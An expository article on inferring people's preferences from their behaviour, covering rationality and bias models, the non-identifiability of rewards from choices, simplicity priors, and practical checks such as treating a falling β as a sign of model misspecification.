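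They tested this on simulated agents with 11 values of θ between 0 and 1. The average error had fallen by 90% by step 45 and was 0.009 after 100 steps. Nearby values, such as 0.4 and 0.6, were hard to tell apart at first. An artificial assistant that used these estimates learned to leave alone agents with good memories, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful ones where to go.

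The conditions were favourable because the observer knew the reward, the layout and the way memories decay, and had to estimate only one number. The experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a memory limit when the goal is known, which is the reverse of preference inference. An observer could measure someone's forgetfulness on a task with a known goal and then use that estimate in other tasks, as with calibrating β.

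### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues found that biased agents can reveal more about their preferences than rational ones, provided the observer models the bias correctly. They started from the standard equation for computing action values and altered one part at a time, for example by shortening the planning horizon to make an agent myopic.

On small random problems, every bias tested except one had at least one setting that gave better inference than perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. A grid with holes in the ice illustrates why biases can help. A rational walker steers away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so this move doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. A strong optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward.

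Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. The observer had to infer which of four reward functions a merging driver had, starting at a probability of 0.25 each. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four, and the observer learned almost nothing. When it planned three steps ahead, a driver who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake, while the others merged. The geometric mean of the probability that the observer gave to the true reward function rose to 0.50, compared with 0.44 when the driver planned five steps ahead.

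The same biases mislead an observer who has the wrong model. Suppose a myopic agent on a grid goes to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to the agent as the large one. Because of errors like this, an observer who uses the noise model can do worse than one who keeps the prior.

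A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. Observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those who assumed noisy rationality. So did observers who assumed the wrong kind of myopia, such as a heavy discount on future rewards when the agent had a short horizon. However, the noisy-rationality observers used a fixed β of 10, which is high for agents that were making mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done with a fitted β. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β made up for much of the harm from myopia but didn't help with optimism.

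### Learning the bias from data

If nobody knows which biases a person has, an observer might try to learn the planner, the whole mapping from rewards to behaviour, instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Without restrictions on the planner, behaviour can't determine the rewards at all, as the next section explains, so they made two assumptions.

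The first assumption is that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. The second is either that the observer knows the rewards for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. If the observer knows some of the rewards, the observer trains a neural network to predict the person's behaviour from them, then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that would explain the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks. If the observer instead assumes that the person is close to optimal, the observer first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

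Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated agent in grid mazes. Six were optimal or had a bias, such as naive discounting or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of the same agents. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method also had the rewards for 7,000 of them. The scores show how much reward a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

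| Method | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to assume noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 89 |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but the gain had little to do with bias. Most of it came from not having to know in advance whether the agent was noisy. Learning did no better than assuming optimality for agents without noise, and learning without known rewards did about as well as assuming noisy rationality for noisy agents. The clearest exception was noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning with known rewards scored 99 and assuming noisy rationality scored about 76.

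The bottom row shows that exact planning scored 96 on agents without noise, even though it ignored their biases. The neural network's approximations therefore did more harm there than the wrong model of the agent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approach won't be practical until such networks get better at planning.

They also tried the second method without first training the network to imitate an optimal agent. This version was the best at predicting an optimal agent's moves in new mazes, at 72% compared with 64% for the full method, but its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. This illustrates Christiano's point that accurate prediction alone can't separate what a person wants from how they plan.

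### Choosing between a noise model and a bias model

A noise model with a fitted β has only one number to estimate and is hard to misuse, because when the agent's behaviour makes little sense, β falls and the observer becomes less certain. This works well enough when a bias makes people look unreliable, but it fails in cases like the smoker's, where the bias makes the person look reliable.

A bias model can correct that error, but the observer might choose the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer whose only bias model is hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. Observers also have no standard list of biases to choose from. *What are biases, anyway?*,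 an essay by a researcher who built many toy examples of biased agents, reports that the word covers very different kinds of mathematical object and that none of the examples seemed universal.

Even with the right kind of bias, the estimate can depend on details that seem unimportant. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who has five days to do a task and whose costs and benefits vary randomly from day to day. Waiting can then be rational, because tomorrow may be a better day. The person in their example has no present bias. An analyst knows the average and spread of the daily payoffs but guesses the shape of their distribution, then estimates a present-bias factor, where 1 means no bias and lower values mean that the person discounts everything after today. The correct shape was uniform:

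| Assumed shape of the payoffs | Estimated present-bias factor |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Gumbel | 0.56 |

The Gumbel shape, which gives the worst answer, is the one that produces the noisy-rationality rule. The analyst would have trouble detecting the mistake from the data. Going by the likelihoods that Heidhues and Strack report, the analyst would need about 700 people's completion times to make the correct shape 20 times as probable as the Gumbel, and well over 100,000 to make it 20 times as probable as the normal. They also prove that an analyst who assumes nothing about the shape can't learn anything about present bias from completion times alone. Alice's last-minute paper therefore doesn't show that she procrastinates, since she may have been waiting for a free afternoon.

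An observer using a noise model tends to interpret a person's mistakes as preferences. A bias model can lead the observer to dismiss real preferences as mistakes, which is worse if the observer plans to overrule the person. An observer with enough biases to choose from could dismiss any choice as a mistake.

When a repeated mistake is plausible, the best default is to include both kinds of agent among the hypotheses, as Evans and colleagues did, and to keep a noise parameter in each. This takes more computation, and the result will often be less certain than either model would give alone. Where the two explanations imply different preferences, the observer should look for choices they predict differently, such as a detour around the donut shop. Heidhues and Strack suggest asking people each day what they would pay to be excused from the task. In their example, five days of answers gave no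 useful estimate of present bias, but 20 days gave a precise one, provided that the analyst already knew the person's long-run discount rate.

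## Preferences that no amount of behaviour can settle

If a contented smoker and a smoker who wants to quit but has cravings both smoke on 73% of evenings, an observer can't tell them apart by counting cigarettes. The same is true of any two hypotheses that assign the same probability to the agent's behaviour in every setting the observer sees. Their likelihood ratio is always 1, so prior odds of 9 to 1 are still 9 to 1 after a million evenings.

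This differs from weak evidence, such as the choices of fruit at β = 0.1, which eventually overturned those odds. Likelihoods can be equal even if the observer knows exactly how the agent turns preferences into choices, and the problem is much worse if the observer doesn't.

### Different rewards, same choices

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker a reward of 2 tonight from pleasure and −3 tomorrow from ill health, and the smoker discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per day. Smoking is worth 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 compared with going without. A second smoker doesn't mind ill health but finds cigarettes unpleasant, with a reward of −0.7 each. At β = 1, both smoke on 33% of evenings, although only the first enjoys smoking and fears the consequences.

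Ng, Harada and Russell described the general recipe in 1999 and called it potential-based reward shaping. Pick any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses it when it leaves. Over the whole future these terms cancel, except for the −Φ(s) of the current state. Every action value in that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the choices stay the same at every β, and also in Rust's models.

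In the smoking example, the potential is −3 on any day after a cigarette and 0 on other days. The change subtracts 2.7 from the reward for smoking and cancels the 3 units of harm the next day, which turns the first smoker's rewards into the second's.

Ng, Harada and Russell wanted a safe way to give learning machines hints, such as a small reward for getting closer to a goal. Their method keeps the best policy the same, which also means that observed behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. Suppose a grid has 144 states with four actions in each, and the reward can depend on both state and action, so there are 576 rewards to infer. Even if the observer knows β, γ and the exact probability of every action, the choices fix only three differences per state, or 432 numbers in all. The observer can choose the other 144 freely and still find rewards that fit perfectly.

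Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Yet no number of trips could reveal some preferences about hills. Suppose every traveller loses one unit of reward for each metre climbed and gains one for each metre descended. All routes from a given home to a given office have the same net change in height, so this preference adds the same amount to each route and never affects which one the traveller chooses, though it might well affect where they choose to live.

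### Changing the consequences

The invisible preference doesn't matter to someone recommending routes between fixed places. Rawat and Rust list this ambiguity among the problems that economists and machine-learning researchers share, but it affects the two groups differently. An agent trained to work in the same environment as its demonstrators can use any of the equivalent reward functions, whereas economists want to predict the effects of changes such as a lower car tax.

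Some predictions are still safe. The table shows how often each smoker would smoke, at β = 1, after various changes:

| Change | Enjoys smoking, minds the harm | Dislikes smoking, ignores the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A tax that costs the smoker 0.5 per cigarette | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Cigarettes become harmless | 0.88 | 0.33 |

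The tax subtracts the same known amount under both hypotheses, so they still predict the same behaviour. The other two changes affect how much tomorrow's harm counts towards tonight's choice, so the hypotheses then predict different behaviour. An observer who saw the smoker's choices after either of these changes would soon know which hypothesis was true.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a general result by Amin and Singh. If an agent is optimal, observers can resolve the ambiguity by seeing how it behaves under all possible dynamics (the rules for where actions lead). One well-chosen change may be enough to decide between two particular hypotheses, as in the smokers example.

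Economists reached similar conclusions independently. Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone can't reveal whether people care about the future, because an analyst can always explain them with a discount factor of 0 and suitable immediate rewards, as with the smoker who ignores the harm. In 2002 Magnac and Thesmar showed that if the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen shocks and the reward for one reference action in every state, the choices determine all the other rewards. They also showed that an analyst can learn about the discount factor from something that changes an action's future consequences but not its immediate reward. Smokers who know they are genetically protected from the harm would provide such evidence, if they enjoyed cigarettes as much as everyone else.

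Fixing the reward for a reference action is called normalisation, and it can produce a precise but wrong answer. Suppose an analyst sets the reward for not smoking to 0 every day, which seems a natural choice. This rules out, by assumption, a smoker who minds the harm and so gets −3 on the day after a cigarette whether or not they smoke again. The analyst will conclude that such a smoker dislikes cigarettes, and predict that they would smoke on 33% of evenings if cigarettes were harmless, when the true figure is 88%. Normalisation does not distort predictions about the effect of a known tax, but it needs a justification from outside the data when used to predict the effect of safer cigarettes.

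### When the observer doesn't know how the agent chooses

So far the observer has known that the agent follows the noisy-rationality rule. Without that knowledge, even the direction of a preference is uncertain. Someone who always chooses cake over salad could be any of these:

- a rational agent who loves cake
- a perfectly anti-rational agent who hates cake and always does the opposite of what would serve it best
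- an agent with no preference that takes cake automatically

When β is negative, the noisy-rationality rule describes the anti-rational agent. Flipping the signs of both β and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged, just as doubling one and halving the other does. Observers normally exclude this agent without comment by requiring β to be at least 0.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the problem more generally, representing a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Like Christiano, they assume that the observer can already predict what the person would do in any situation, so the only task left is to split π into p and R.

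They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. They also prove that for any planner capable of producing the behaviour, some reward function will make it do so.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of a person's behaviour given their reward function is an average over all the planners they might have. The observer can't compute it without a prior over planners. Suppose there are four possible planners for the choice between cake and salad, and the observer starts at even odds on which dish the person prefers:

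| Planner | Takes cake if it prefers | Equal prior | Trusting prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what it wants | Cake | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Does the opposite | Salad | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Always takes cake | Either | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Always takes salad | Neither | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Seeing the person take cake leaves the probability that they prefer it at 0.50 under the equal prior, but raises it to 0.80 under the trusting prior. It then stays at 0.80 however many cakes the person eats, because every planner consistent with the first choice also predicts all the later ones. The observer learns something about the person's tastes only by assuming that people usually do what they want.

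### How badly a helper could do

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that limits how well an observer can avoid the problem by acting cautiously, so as to do reasonably well whatever the person wants. For any policy the observer follows, there is a reward function under which its regret, or policy loss, is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

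Suppose a helper has to serve either cake or salad, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The largest possible regret is 2, from serving a dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A helper who always serves cake can incur this full regret. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst case. With ten dishes, the expected regret from choosing at random can be as high as 1.8.

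This describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a helper who assumes people like what they choose will probably do badly.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Results like this, known as no-free-lunch theorems, are common in machine learning. For example, without any assumptions, no method can predict new data better than chance on average. The usual remedy is a prior that favours simple explanations, a form of Occam's razor. The anti-rational cake-hater seems a needlessly complicated explanation for eating cake, so one might expect the same remedy to work here.

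To make simplicity precise, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. They then consider three "degenerate" pairs, which are general versions of the three cake-eaters:

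| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: ignores the rewards and returns the person's policy | 0 for everything |

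The argument that these pairs are about as simple as any explanation could be has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the person's policy by running the planner on the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can turn it into each degenerate pair with a few lines of code.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the minimum.

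If we take the correct pair of planner and preferences, reverse every preference, and change the planner to act on the opposite of whatever preferences it is given, the behaviour stays the same. The reversed pair takes only a few more bits to describe, since the program needs only two extra minus signs. A simplicity prior therefore can't be relied on to tell a person's real preferences from their exact opposites.

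In a talk on the paper, Armstrong says the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other definitions of simplicity, but all of them still allow degenerate explanations. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple fails because a reward of 0 for everything is as simple as possible. Requiring only the planner to be simple fails because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a person is indifferent in half of all situations and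 greedy in the rest.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner | Proved |
| Any policy for helping risks at least half the largest possible regret | Proved, by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations | Proved for a "reasonable" description language |
| Reversing both the planner and the rewards hardly changes the complexity | Proved for a "reasonable" description language |
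| The sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the simplest | Conjectured |

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express steps such as reversing a pair, or building a degenerate pair from a policy, in at most c bits, where c is a number that seems intuitively small. The claims about simplicity are false in some unreasonable languages, such as one where the single character 0 stands for a particular person's correct planner and reward function. But designing that language would require already knowing the planner and reward function.

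Even when c is small, a simplicity prior can favour one explanation over another. A difference of ten bits corresponds to prior odds of about 1,000 to 1, so two explanations of "comparable" complexity can have very different probabilities. If a language describes planners as maximising rewards, the two minus signs might add ten bits to the cake-hater explanation, making it much less probable under the prior. A language that describes planners as minimising rewards would favour the cake-hater explanation by the same amount. The choice of language would then act as an assumption about people.

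Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for their conjecture. The first is that a sensible account of a person has to include a lot of detail about their biases. In anchoring experiments, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need the size of that effect for every product and every person. The second argument is that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a particular account must contain information about its author's outlook as well as the person's behaviour. The third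 argument is that people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes and haven't found one.

None of these is a proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably amount to a solution. A serious counterargument is that the shortest description of what a person does may describe someone with certain goals and certain flawed ways of pursuing them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the sensible pair plus a few lines to disguise it. If the disguise took 20 bits, the simplicity prior would favour the sensible pair by about a million to one.

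Whether this works depends on how the shortest description is organised. A simulation of a person's brain would reproduce their behaviour without labelling any part of it as a goal or an error, and adding those labels would take extra bits. The conjecture seems more likely to hold for people, whose wants and biases are hard to separate, than for a chess program with a separate scoring function. If the conjecture is false, the degenerate pairs are less of a threat, but the reversed pair is still a threat because the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

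### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorems apply to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which preferences are likely. They hope a small set will be enough to infer the rest from data.

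Existing methods make such assumptions. Some require β to be at least 0, and Shah and colleagues assumed near-optimality when no rewards were known. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues (2018) put a simplicity prior on the reward function alone and fixed the planner, assuming that the agent takes the best action except for occasional random ones. Fixing the planner excludes the anti-rational cake-hater from the hypotheses, so a simplicity prior can choose between goals as usual. The method also considers the possibility that the agent is a device with no goal, which covers the person who takes cake automatically.

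Even a weak assumption can be useful. If the observer knows that a person hates being burned and sees them pull their hand away from a flame, the observer can conclude that the person isn't anti-rational about flames. If the person's planner works the same way when they choose food, they aren't anti-rational about cake either. But the observer can't infer the dislike of burns or the consistency of the planner from the behaviour. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, so an observer who adopts the assumptions that people share has to decide whose assumptions to use.

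### What people say and how they think

If someone eats cake and then says "I wish I hadn't", the remark doesn't settle what they prefer. As Christiano's argument implies, speech is part of the policy, so Theorem 1 covers it too. An anti-rational speaker would describe their preferences wrongly. Speech becomes separate evidence only if the observer assumes that people usually try to say what they want and have some idea of what it is. That is also a normative assumption, though few people would object to it. The assumption doesn't justify taking every statement at face value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed people's reports of their own values, and others in which people failed to notice their own biases.

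How an agent arrives at its choices is another kind of evidence, because two agents can compute the same policy differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who holds a full house, kings over tens. Only an improbable four tens would beat her, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

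If she were a computer program, reading the code could show which explanation is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 0.5. Reading the code could also distinguish the three cake-eaters. The cake-lover and the cake-hater would both compare the dishes, with the first taking the better one and the second the worse, while the automatic eater wouldn't compare them at all.

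This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a brain has no variable names. For a human player, the practical method is to watch her play other hands, such as ones where she knows what Bob is holding. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret each other this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

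### Simple goals that few policies achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, disagrees that behaviour alone is insufficient. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues that a utility function is a good explanation of an agent if it is simple and the agent is unusually good at achieving it. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, gives this formula for the probability that an agent has utility function U:

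P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy scores at least as well on U as the agent's policy)

K(U) is the complexity of U in bits. The summary's wording refers to random policies that do worse than the agent, but its formula correctly counts those that do at least as well. *Project proposal: Testing the IBP definition of agent* writes the formula as 2^(g − K(U)), where g measures how few random policies do at least as well as the agent. If one policy in 1,024 does, g is 10 bits.

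To test the formula on the three cake-eaters, suppose that a random policy tosses a coin at every meal, and that the utility functions take 5 bits for no preference, 10 for loving cake and 11 for hating it. After ten cakes in a row, only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the agent at getting cake, so the weight of "loves cake" rises by a factor of 1,024. The weight of "hates cake" doesn't change, because an agent that hates cake has done as badly as possible and every random policy does at least as well. The weight of "no preference" doesn't change either, because all policies tie.

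| Cakes in a row | Loves cake | Hates cake | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

So the formula gives the answer most people would give. It also penalises contrived utility functions, which is Kosoy's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Suppose someone chooses between cake and salad 20 times with no pattern. A utility function that rewards exactly that sequence gains 20 bits, because only one random policy in 2²⁰ would match it. But describing the sequence also takes about 20 bits, so the function scores no better than the hypothesis that the person has no preference.

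The formula rejects the cake-hater because it assumes that agents tend to be good at getting what they want. That looks like a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a general one that doesn't require a list of human biases. It doesn't contradict their theorems, which concern only simplicity.

The choice of random policies is a further assumption. Suppose people choose by habit, so that a random policy takes cake every time or salad every time, with equal probability. Half of all random policies then match the cake-eater, however many cakes there are, and the probability of "loves cake" never rises above 0.06.

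Kosoy expects the inferred utility function to be stable only for agents that pursue their goals very effectively, and accepts that there is no natural way to assign one to a rock. Kosoy also conjectured that if an ideal agent is optimal for two utility functions, they must be nearly the same. In the online discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change a utility function where the agent's policy never reaches, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". If the agent never orders soup, changing the utility of everything that would follow from ordering soup leaves its policy optimal. Another reader pointed out that a very capable agent could get a low score, because a program that searches for good actions can be short. Kosoy replied that the current version is only a toy model, and that a realistic one would have to account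 for the computation required.

The formula also handles systematic errors badly. Suppose the would-be quitter makes 20 choices that affect their health, taking the healthy option in 15 and smoking in the other five. If they value health throughout, about one random policy in 48 does at least as well. If they value health but like cigarettes, they have made no mistakes, and only about one random policy in a million does as well. Even if the exception for cigarettes takes 8 extra bits to describe, the formula favours it by 85 to 1. The lapses count as a preference because a regular lapse takes few bits to describe, and more evenings of smoking would increase the odds further.

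## Checking whether the data or the assumptions produced the answer

A confident posterior can come from informative behaviour or from strong assumptions, and it looks the same either way. The five checks below help to distinguish these cases. They are ordered by effort, from looking at the prior to running an experiment on the agent.

### Compare the prior with the posterior

The observer should do this for each unknown separately. Suppose the canteen observer starts with a Gaussian prior on d with a standard deviation of 1, then sees the seven salads and three burgers. The standard deviation falls to 0.99 if β is 0.1, to 0.55 if β is 1 and to 0.17 if β is 4. When β is 0.1, the observer learns almost nothing from the lunches, so any conclusion about d comes from the prior. In the robot example, comparisons of routes around a rug narrow the posterior on the rug's weight but don't change the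 posterior on the goal's weight.

If β and d are both uncertain, the observer should also compare the product βd, since the lunches may determine it fairly well while leaving β and d individually uncertain.

Passing this check doesn't mean that the observer learned the right thing. The observer's posterior changed a lot after the smoker's seven cigarettes, but mostly because the observer assumed that every evening was independent.

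### Vary β and the prior

The next step is to repeat the inference with every β and prior the observer could defend. The table gives the probability that the canteen customer prefers salad at all (d = 2 or 0.5, rather than −1). The sceptical prior gives d = −1 a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly between d = 2 and d = 0.5.

| β | Equal priors | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
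| 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 4 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

An observer who is sure that β is at least 1 can conclude that the customer probably prefers salad, but if 0.3 is also plausible, the observer needs to see more lunches to convince a sceptic. The estimated strength of the preference varies more with β than its direction does, as the canteen example showed. The range of β also needs to be justified, because a range that reaches 0 will undermine any conclusion.

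Varying β and the prior does not test assumptions that every run shares. For example, if the observer has overlooked the soup, all six numbers in the table are calculated without it.

### Recover known preferences from simulated agents

Simulating agents from the prior shows whether the assumed preferences lead to believable behaviour. The observer can then run the inference on the simulated choices to check whether it recovers the preferences that produced them. With ten lunches, β = 1 and equal priors, the true hypothesis gets the highest posterior probability in 89% of simulations if d is 2, in 90% if d is −1, but in only 66% if d is 0.5. Ten lunches are therefore rather few for detecting a slight preference. The same test also reveals programming errors and samplers that haven't converged.

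If the simulated agents follow the assumed rule exactly, the test can't show whether real agents do. A harder test uses simulated agents that make mistakes the observer's model leaves out. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ran such a test on three grids with lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a distant goal whose reward the observer had to infer. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated agents underestimated that chance and others gave too little weight to later rewards, while the observer assumed they did neither. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the gap between the agents' real and assumed policies, and small gaps never caused large errors.

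Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a spacecraft landing game, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers moved the observer's model in steps from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the observer had only one number to infer and the last model in the series was correct by construction, since the imitation policy also generated the behaviour being observed.

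### Compare predictions with behaviour

The observer can fit the model to some of the choices and predict the rest, or check whether simulated choices resemble the real ones. The result can depend on which features they compare. Suppose the customer took the seven salads first and then the three burgers. The totals fit the model well. But if the lunches were independent and the customer's tastes stayed the same, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely, and only 2 of them put all three burgers at the start or the end. The customer's tastes may therefore have changed.

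A failed prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, but a model can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the agent's preferences. For example, a contented smoker and one who wants to quit but has cravings may smoke equally often. How much this matters depends on the observer's purpose. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that an observer can imitate someone successfully with the wrong rewards, but needs the right ones to understand what that person wants.

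### Change the environment

Models that agree about current behaviour may disagree about behaviour in new circumstances. Three pairs of values fit the canteen customer's 70% salads equally well. If salad now involves a wait that costs the customer 0.7, they make different predictions:

| β | d | Salads now | Salads with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 70% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% | 54% |
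| 4 | 0.21 | 70% | 12% |

A few weeks of long queues would rule out at least one of these pairs, which no number of ordinary lunches could do. For this test to work, the observer has to know how much the agent minds waiting.

This is the most informative of the five checks, but it covers only what the change affects. For example, raising the price of cigarettes won't distinguish contented smokers from quitters with cravings if both groups respond the same way.

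### A falling β as an alarm

Estimating β along with the preferences gives the observer a further check for little extra work. If some hypothesis explains the behaviour well, a high β fits. If none does, the agent looks erratic under all of them, so the estimate of β falls and the posterior moves back towards the prior. This happened in part with the agent that picked six apples and four pears, and would have happened in the same way had the agent been picking the ripest fruit all along.

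Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied this idea to a small drone that shares a room with someone walking. They call β "model confidence" because they use it to measure how well the model fits the person, rather than how rational the person is. In the drone's model, the person heads straight for a known destination. At each step the drone updates its beliefs over about ten values of β, giving older evidence less weight. If the person swerves, its estimate of β falls, the predicted positions spread out and the drone replans to leave more room. It rejects any plan with more than a 1% predicted chance of collision at some point along the way.

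Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, which either inferred β or kept it at 0.05 or 10:

| Setting | Result of inferring β |
|---|---|
| Known destination, clear floor | About as safe and fast as both fixed values |
| Coffee spill missing from the drone's model | Kept further from the person and arrived sooner |
| Third destination missing from the drone's model | Similar distance, but several seconds faster |

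Inferring β helped when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete. But the two fixed values were extreme, and a moderate one might have narrowed the gap. A later paper, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), updates β similarly. The system's designers choose the low-confidence value based on how wide a range of human actions they want to guard against.

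The drone only had to predict where someone would go, but Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied the alarm to preferences in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In the experiments, people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could explain their movements by three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It considered nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and 19 sets of weights on these features, all scaled to length 1 so that β had the same meaning for each.

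Twelve people gave demonstrations with different aims:

- When they tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights a high β.
- When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the posterior stayed spread over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.
- When they did this from a different starting position, some of their movements also avoided the laptop. The robot then became confident that they cared about the laptop.
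- When they tried to keep the cup close to the table, single demonstrations gave unclear answers even though the robot had the right feature. People lowered the cup gradually, while the best path under the robot's formula dropped it to the table at once. All 12 demonstrations together identified the right weights.

The last two cases show that the alarm can fail to sound when a feature the person cares about is missing, and can also sound when nothing is missing.

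Bobu and colleagues also wanted the robot to learn from a push on its arm during a task, which left no time for the full calculation. They estimated β by comparing the person's push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in a push and λ is the cost of effort. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to end up slightly nearer the table, u is much larger than u*, so β is low. The robot uses earlier trials with other people to convert β into a probability that the push was about a known feature. The lower that probability, the smaller its update.

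Another 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks, two of which involved a feature missing from its hypotheses. In those two, estimating β brought the robot's behaviour closer to what the person wanted than a fixed β did (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. The robot still didn't learn the missing preference, but it avoided learning a false one. The other two tasks showed no significant difference.

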